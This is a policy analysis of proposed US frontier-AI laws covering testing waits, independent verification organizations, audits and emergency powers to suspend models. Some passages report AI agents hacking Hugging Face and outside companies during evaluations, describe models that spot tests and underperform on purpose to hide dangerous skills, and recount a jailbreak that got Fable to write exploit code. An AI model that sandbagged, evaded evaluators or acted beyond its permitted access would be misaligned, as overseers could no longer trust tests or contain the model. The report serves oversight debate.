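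| March 15 to April 14 | Outside testers examine the model | Testers are busy, or the company disputes their methods |
| April 14 | Testers find that users can easily get help with a biological weapon | The government blocks the release |
| May 19 | After three weeks of repairs and two of retesting, the company releases the model | The model fails again |
| May 30 | The company can use the model to help build the next one | The agency extends the wait |

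The release comes 79 days after training ends, or 44 days if the model passes the first time. Some of that time would pass anyway, because companies already spend weeks testing and adjusting a model before release. Under Warner's July bill, the company could release the same model on March 22. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it could release it on March 1 if it was taking part in the program and had supplied everything the Energy Department had asked for.

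The example also shows a problem with the waiting period. From May 19 to May 30, a rival lab could buy access to the model and use it for AI research while the company that built it could not. If the model passed the first time, this would last 46 days. Congress could apply the wait to customers too, but the developer would then have to identify which of its millions of users were doing AI research.

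### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it gets through n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tasks without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. This limit holds only if the test tasks resemble what customers ask for, which is unlikely when some customers are looking for weaknesses.

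Testing methods are also immature. In its review of an OpenAI proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what the proposed system would need "has yet to be built," including the measurement methods and the bodies that would assess models. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory testing and audits but worries that they will be ineffective. He can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game.

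Testing can itself cause harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was being evaluated with safeguards that the company had deliberately left off. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A federal program that tested every frontier model would need much better containment. It would also collect the weights of every leading American model, which would make it a target for foreign spies.

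A test can be worth requiring even if it doesn't prove that a model is safe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems its own tests found. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, and that companies should try out rough methods early and keep revising them. Congress could take the same approach by letting an agency update the tests instead of writing them into law.

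How much a law relies on a test should depend on the result. If testers watch a model guide a beginner through making a pathogen, that is good evidence for holding the model back, at least until the company fixes the problem or shows the test was unrealistic. A clean result is weaker evidence and shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei accepts this, since under his plan companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

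### Models that recognize a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous skill. Either would make it look safer than it is. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the 3/n formula only works if the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly anticipates this. Its definition of scheming includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives," and it calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but doesn't define them. If "blind" means that the testers don't know whose model they are testing, this would prevent favoritism but wouldn't address the problem of a model recognizing the test.

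Access to the weights is more useful because testers can train a copy of the model on a dangerous task and see how well it does, which makes hidden skills easier to detect. Both Senate bills would give the government this access. Bad behavior is harder to bring out than skill, because testers can't easily train a model to show how it would behave when unobserved.

The best approach for that is to watch the model at work. Cantwell's continuous testing could do this after release, and Amodei's evaluators inside companies could do it earlier, while staff use the model on real projects. But this depends on companies letting the evaluators see enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-like access, but Zvi reports that evaluators are getting less, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

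### Does the government have the staff?

It doesn't have enough now. CAISI's budget is small, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money for the Energy Department's program.

By a rough calculation, the problem seems fixable. If each evaluation takes ten people four weeks, testing 30 models a year would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. At $400,000 each, they would cost around $10 million a year. Testing 200 models would take about 174 people and $70 million. Computing, secure facilities and tests of longer tasks could multiply these figures several times, but the total would still be small for the federal government, and Congress could charge developers a fee to cover it.

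Hiring testers is harder than funding them, because AI companies pay far more than the government does. Amodei and Cantwell would both let private testers do some of the work. If Congress passes a testing law before there are enough testers, models will wait in a queue, and companies will press officials to approve them without proper testing. Congress could avoid this by requiring tests for only the few most capable models at first and adding others as the staff grows.

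### Does delay help China?

The argument that delay helps China is stronger against a 90-day wait than against the 30-day review in Trump's order. Amodei himself says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, so 90 days could use up a quarter of it or more.

The real cost should be lower, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, the work they do in 90 days with the old one would have taken 90/s days with the new one. The time lost is therefore:

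90 × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model speeds up research by 20%, the company loses 15 days, and if it doubles the speed, the company loses 45. The wait therefore sets the company back most when AI is contributing a lot to its own improvement, which is also when people most need time to check what is happening. The losses also add up over several generations of models. With two waits a year at double speed, the company would lose 90 days, a large part of the American lead.

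Amodei would make up for this by tightening controls on chip sales to China, cutting off Chinese customers' remote access to data centers, and protecting model weights from theft. He thinks the US lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. His plan depends on those controls working, and it makes Chinese cooperation less likely. Chinese officials already suspect that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to hold their country back, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

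Warner and Cantwell put more weight on cooperation. Warner wants the US to work with China and other countries against shared threats, and Cantwell has proposed a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, like the Cold War hotline to Moscow. Such a line would be useful in a crisis, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

Warner's 21-day rule and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cost much less research time, since neither restricts how a company uses a new model internally.

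## Independent auditors and who licenses them

Because the government has few testers of its own, some lawmakers want private organizations to check AI companies' safety work. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would go further by creating a new kind of licensed body, the independent verification organization (IVO).

### Following the plan and having a good plan

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two checks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes much longer.

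A company with a nearly worthless plan can pass a compliance audit every year, because the audit checks only whether the company followed the plan. If a framework promises that senior managers will review the test results for every new model, for example, an auditor can check compliance by asking for the minutes and seeing that the managers met. An auditor judging the plan's adequacy would also have to ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether the managers understood them, and whether anyone in the room could have stopped the release.

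The FRONTIER Act uses both checks. Section 4 would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Section 5 would also require the very large ones, probably about five companies, to have an IVO assess whether their safety work is adequate.

### The yearly compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire an auditor within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor would not need a license but would need to have worked with experts on frontier model safety. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

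The company must give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but could make it hard for the auditor to defend a finding months later. The final report covers whether the company substantially complied, any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and the quality of the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

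Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, would apparently get an unredacted copy of anything a company redacts. Oddly, the Attorney General, who would have to sue over a violation, could request only the redacted audit report.

### Getting and keeping a license

Licensing an IVO would work like this:

1. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules. They must make IVOs disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.
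2. An applicant submits a plan. It lists the tests and measurements the applicant would use, how it would recommend repairs and check them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It also covers staff qualifications and subcontractors.
3. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the bill's safety standard. Expert panels on particular risks can advise.
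4. Each very large developer chooses a licensed IVO and hires it.

The finding in step 3 is very demanding if officials read it literally. No set of tests can ensure that a model is safe, so an honest applicant could not promise it. Officials would probably accept a plan that reflects the best available methods.

The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if it lost its independence or broke its other duties. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified fail to meet the safety standard, unless it shows that it reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer did not make.

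This gives IVOs a good reason to report bad news. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to pick out the two or three that matter.

The process could take a long time to start. Companies have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due on August 28, 2027. If the first license followed on February 1, 2028, companies would have until February 1, 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessments might arrive in August 2029.

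### From assessment to referral

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models a company uses only internally. Companies could impose security rules only if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its access.

It must report at least every six months. If a report arrived on March 1, the next steps would be:

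| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| March 15 | The company tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations |
| March 22 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| March 31 | The company sends the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's March 1 report |

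Sending the report to the company and officials at the same time makes it harder for the company to get the wording softened first. An IVO that changes its mind about an earlier clean report, perhaps because a model has developed a new skill, has seven days to send a supplement. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident.

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider suspending the model. The 72 hours run from the determination, so a cautious IVO could spend weeks deciding whether its evidence is good enough before that period begins.

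### The June draft

The House draft from June 2026 covered more companies. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an IVO to check whether it complied with the law and whether its safety work was adequate, according to DLA Piper (2026). CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that audits would have taken place twice a year and that no agency would have gained a veto over releases.

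The July bill keeps the six-month schedule for IVOs but limits them to the top tier. This saves mid-sized developers money and makes sense while qualified assessors are scarce. But a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could build a model as dangerous as any of its competitors', and nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its plan was adequate.

Both versions protect IVOs from lawsuits. Under the July bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that assessed the model only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's rules would automatically be protected, but none of these protections would extend to the developer.

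Some protection from liability is reasonable, since a single billion-dollar claim would bankrupt almost any firm small enough to specialize in this work. But the threat of investor lawsuits helps keep accountants from carelessly approving false accounts. Congress could preserve some of that threat for IVOs by capping their liability at a figure such as several times their annual fees.

### Illinois and California

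Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor checks whether a large developer complied with its framework and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft.

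*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the act as part of a shift from company-written documents to outside verification. Illinois auditors verify compliance, but they do not have to judge whether the framework is any good.

California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. A state agency must take its first steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law does not appear to require any developer to hire an IVO. Governor Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

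An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. If an approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Lawmakers removed this presumption, which would have put victims at a disadvantage whenever a certifier had been too lenient.

| Text | Who must hire an auditor | What the auditor checks | License | Frequency |
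|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers above $500 million revenue | Compliance | None apparent | Yearly from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Apparently nobody | Depends on the audit | State designation | Not applicable |
| June draft | Developers above $500 million revenue | Compliance and adequacy | From CAISI | Every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Large and very large developers | Compliance | None | Yearly |
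| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Very large developers | Adequacy | From the Under Secretary | At least every six months |

### How much risk would pass?

IVOs would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which serves as the benchmark for their assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. A model passes if:

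B > p × L

B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

As a hypothetical, take a model with $5 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The benefits are 500 times as large, so the model passes easily. With the same benefits, other risks would come out like this:

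| Chance of catastrophe | Loss | Expected loss | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $400 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $600 billion | $6 billion | No |

On this reading, a model that was certain to cause a billion-dollar disaster would pass. A model with a 1% chance of killing 38,000 people would also pass if an IVO valued each life at $13 million, close to the figures that federal agencies use for safety rules, because the expected loss would be $4.94 billion.

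Comparing totals also lets companies skip cheap safeguards. Suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of the $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.1%. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $9 million, nine times its cost, but the model passes without it. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether a precaution was worth its cost, and by that test the company should install the filter.

It's also unclear what the benefits should be compared with. If last year's model already provides $4.9 billion of the $5 billion, releasing the new one adds only $100 million. The people who benefit, such as the company's shareholders and customers, may not be the ones who get hurt.

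One argument for weighing benefits is that a rule against any catastrophic risk might block every powerful model, including one that helps researchers cure diseases. A standard that weighs benefits also becomes strict for the worst disasters. At $13 million per life, a million deaths would count as $13 trillion, so a model with $5 billion in benefits would pass only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 1 in 2,600.

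But nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The answer would depend heavily on the IVO's assumptions, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The definition doesn't require this arithmetic, and the Under Secretary could require more cautious methods when setting minimum requirements for assessments. It would be safer for Congress to add two conditions to the bill itself: a limit on the chance of mass deaths, whatever the benefits, and a duty to adopt safeguards that are worth their cost.

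### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model for years, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules. Under its model, the government sets the goal, private verifiers compete to develop better ways of checking whether it is met, and officials revoke the license of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

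The flexibility is an advantage. If Congress had written a list of required tests in 2024, many would be useless now. An IVO could replace an outdated test within weeks, as long as it kept to its approved plan. King also expects private firms to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes, many of whom might not accept a federal salary.

Supporters often point to older industries. A Fortune opinion piece (2026) argues that every transformative technology eventually gets inspectors, auditors and insurers separate from the companies that build it. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

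Fathom's enthusiasm warrants some caution because it could gain a good deal from a law that made companies hire verifiers. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO," the name for an IVO in an early version of SB 813. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies, so it is more independent of the industry than many groups in this debate.

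### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its own IVO and presumably pays it. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers might also avoid an IVO with a reputation for strictness.

The small market makes independent verification organizations (IVOs) more dependent on the companies they assess. Suppose each assessment takes 20 people all year, at $400,000 per person. Each client would then pay $8 million a year, and five clients would pay $40 million. If four IVOs shared the work, most would have a single client, and losing it would put them out of business. An IVO with one client would find it very hard to tell that company its safety work was inadequate.

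The bill has some defenses. An IVO that gives a weak company a clean report could lose its license, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and threats to their independence. But while section 4 explicitly bans financial interests and result-based fees for compliance auditors, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Congress could remove most of the pressure by having officials assign IVOs to companies and pay them from a common fund.

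Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, has cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. A September paper she co-wrote warned about capture and "regulatory moats," rules that protect big companies from new competitors. Outside checks have failed in both finance and aviation. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

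After Enron collapsed, Congress kept outside audits but created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and restricted the consulting work they could sell to audit clients. The FRONTIER Act includes a licensing authority, but it doesn't expressly stop an independent verification organization (IVO) from selling other services to the company it assesses.

### David Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is the best-known critic of outside evaluators and has dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience." In August 2026 he attacked proposals for a "FINRA for AI," named after the body that oversees US stockbrokers. He called the idea a "DMV for AI" because models would queue for tests as drivers do at a licensing office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

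The queue would be a much less serious problem under the FRONTIER Act than under a law that required approval before release, because a company could release a model without waiting for its IVO. Sacks's complaint about independence applies more directly. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told AI company leaders to "stop pretending METR is independent." He considers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff.

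Some of the ties between METR and Anthropic are documented. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) reports that METR grew out of a project at the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had worked with Anthropic's chief executive and held an early position on the trust that helps govern the company. METR denies having a conflict of interest. These past ties don't show that its findings are biased, but a licensing official would have to decide whether the ties are acceptable.

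A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because they learned their trade at the AI companies or among friends who worked there. But if the rule were too lax, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would fill with people hoping for a job at the company they assess. Requiring assessors to sell their shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before working for a company they have assessed would address the worst conflicts while keeping experts eligible.

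Calling AI evaluation "pseudoscience" is an exaggeration. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network, others can repeat the test. Judgments about how a model will behave when nobody is watching are much less reliable. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers disclosed these weaknesses themselves, as people working in an immature science should.

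### Access without a law

OpenAI's latest program is an example of how much access outside evaluators get when no law requires it. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access." On November 16 the company said METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work.

The terms of OpenAI's outside assessments are much narrower than promised. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry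 it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are sensible, because an outsider with full access could leak secrets worth billions of dollars.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would no longer decide what an auditor can see. An independent verification organization (IVO) could ask for any records, staff or systems reasonably necessary for its assessment, and a company that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Slack messages would probably count as records. A company could still dispute what is "reasonably necessary," but it would have to do so in court if the government sued.

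### Auditors who can't order repairs

Bogen's main complaint is that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because a company must describe what it intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, but no provision clearly requires it to carry them out. In the March example, the company could reply on March 15 that it plans to do nothing. The IVO would call this inadequate on March 22, and the Under Secretary would have that opinion by March 31. The company could still keep selling the model, and the bill would require it to publish only a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, which predates its refusal.

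Section 5 penalizes failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, not filing reports and lying in them. The Under Secretary's rules must also address "circumstances mandating corrective action," but it's unclear whether this refers to developers or to IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce can step in only when a catastrophe is imminent, even if a model is much too risky before then. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before that point.

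Publishing a finding of inadequate safeguards would put some pressure on the company, because it would alarm customers and insurers and give strong evidence to anyone who later sued. The Under Secretary could also raise the minimum requirements for every company's framework, which the bill requires officials to review each year. But writing a regulation usually takes many months, and developers may have released several new models by then. It would be more direct to give companies a deadline for fixing serious problems and fine them for each day they are late.

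### An office with no budget

All of this depends on the Under Secretary, whose post the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. Within 180 days, the new office would have to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and changes to models. It would also have to set up systems for receiving confidential reports.

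The June draft gave this work to CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill authorizes no money or special hiring powers for the new office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

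An office like that would struggle to judge an IVO's methods, let alone notice when the IVO had been too lenient with a client. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that officials and IVOs can share its testing methods. The think tank Third Way, which supports compulsory vetting before release, also argues that a system based on IVOs would need a properly funded CAISI.

The weak foundation also means that a Commerce Secretary who opposed the system could easily stop it by leaving the post empty or appointing someone who never issued a license. The one-year clock starts only with the first license, so no company would ever have to hire an IVO. Congress could prevent this by setting a date for the first license and letting CAISI assess the largest developers if no IVO is ready by then.

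## Government power to suspend a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for nearly three weeks. Congress had never given an agency the power to suspend an AI model for safety reasons, so the department used export controls. Several proposals would create such a power and limit it.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

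On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) noted that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

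Officials gave two different reasons. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But officials told Anthropic they were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

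Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Every model tested could also write the exploit code. This is Anthropic's own account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it.

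Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order as based on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments, according to S&P Global. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The department restored some US organizations' access to Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company also promised government testers earlier access, computing power and staff to work with them.

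The order affected Anthropic's competitors too. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the administration had approved.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. BIS sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, according to Just Security. This one relied on a rule about military intelligence users and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging technology power.

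The military intelligence rule fits the order badly because it applies to specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order also covered a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a visa.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable releases nothing, because customers get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

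The government could reply that a foreign lab might distill Fable by training its own model on Fable's answers. But the regulations also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce had a stronger case for controlling foreign employees' direct access to the weights, since the weights are the technology itself, but that would justify only a small part of the order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

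On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick three questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026): what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would lead him to restore access. The four were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Five weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and section 8 of the bill has a rule on each of these points.

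### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." An order could be narrow. For instance, it could apply only to certain customers, or only to use of the model without a particular safeguard. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the process has two stages:

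1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

Every order must state what would end it. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the evidence and demonstrate that it supports the order. However, the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, which makes the hearing less independent than a trial.

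A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is less than a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so a reckless one might pay it and carry on. The criminal penalty should worry executives more, because anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except on constitutional grounds, a company can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, there would be no ordinary court review, although the bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it without such review.

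The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may not prevent another export letter, because a later Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, the reason Lutnick stated. The company would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

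### Rival proposals

Anthropic objected to how the government suspended its models but supports letting it block unsafe releases. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the usual catastrophic-risk levels, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

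Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, but BIS is part of Commerce, so it's unclear whether this would rule out another export letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It is weaker on suspension, because the model would stay available until a judge rules.

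Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, from July 2026, would require companies to maintain a "technical capability" to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The Associated Press reported in December that a required kill switch was among the leading ideas in Congress, though lawmakers had reached no consensus on a bill.

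California's SB 1047 included an earlier version of the shutdown rule that would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not specifically authorize any official to order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill with a "duty of care" that would have required companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to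 challenge those decisions in federal court. They were still discussing how far the blocking power should go, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

The main advantage of a duty of care over an emergency power is that it would apply long before a catastrophe was close. But it was unclear what would count as reasonable care, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The talks stalled later that month. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

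In the table, a dash means that the published summaries of a proposal don't cover the point.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Lieu's bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal government, details undecided |
| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from three listed causes | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents | The model is unsafe |
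| For how long | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | — | — | Undecided |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court after a final order | A judge decides from the start | — | Federal court |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison | — | — | Undecided |

### A hypothetical cyberattack case

Suppose an outside evaluator completes its assessment of a model on public sale on October 1 and finds that the model will write working attacks on the control software of many electric utilities. Criminals have started asking for such attacks, and one could cause $3 billion in damage. The developer is large enough that both texts apply to it. The dates when officials act and the week the judge takes are assumptions.

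| Date | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| October 4 | Deadline for the evaluator to alert the Secretary | Deadline for the evaluator to alert Commerce |
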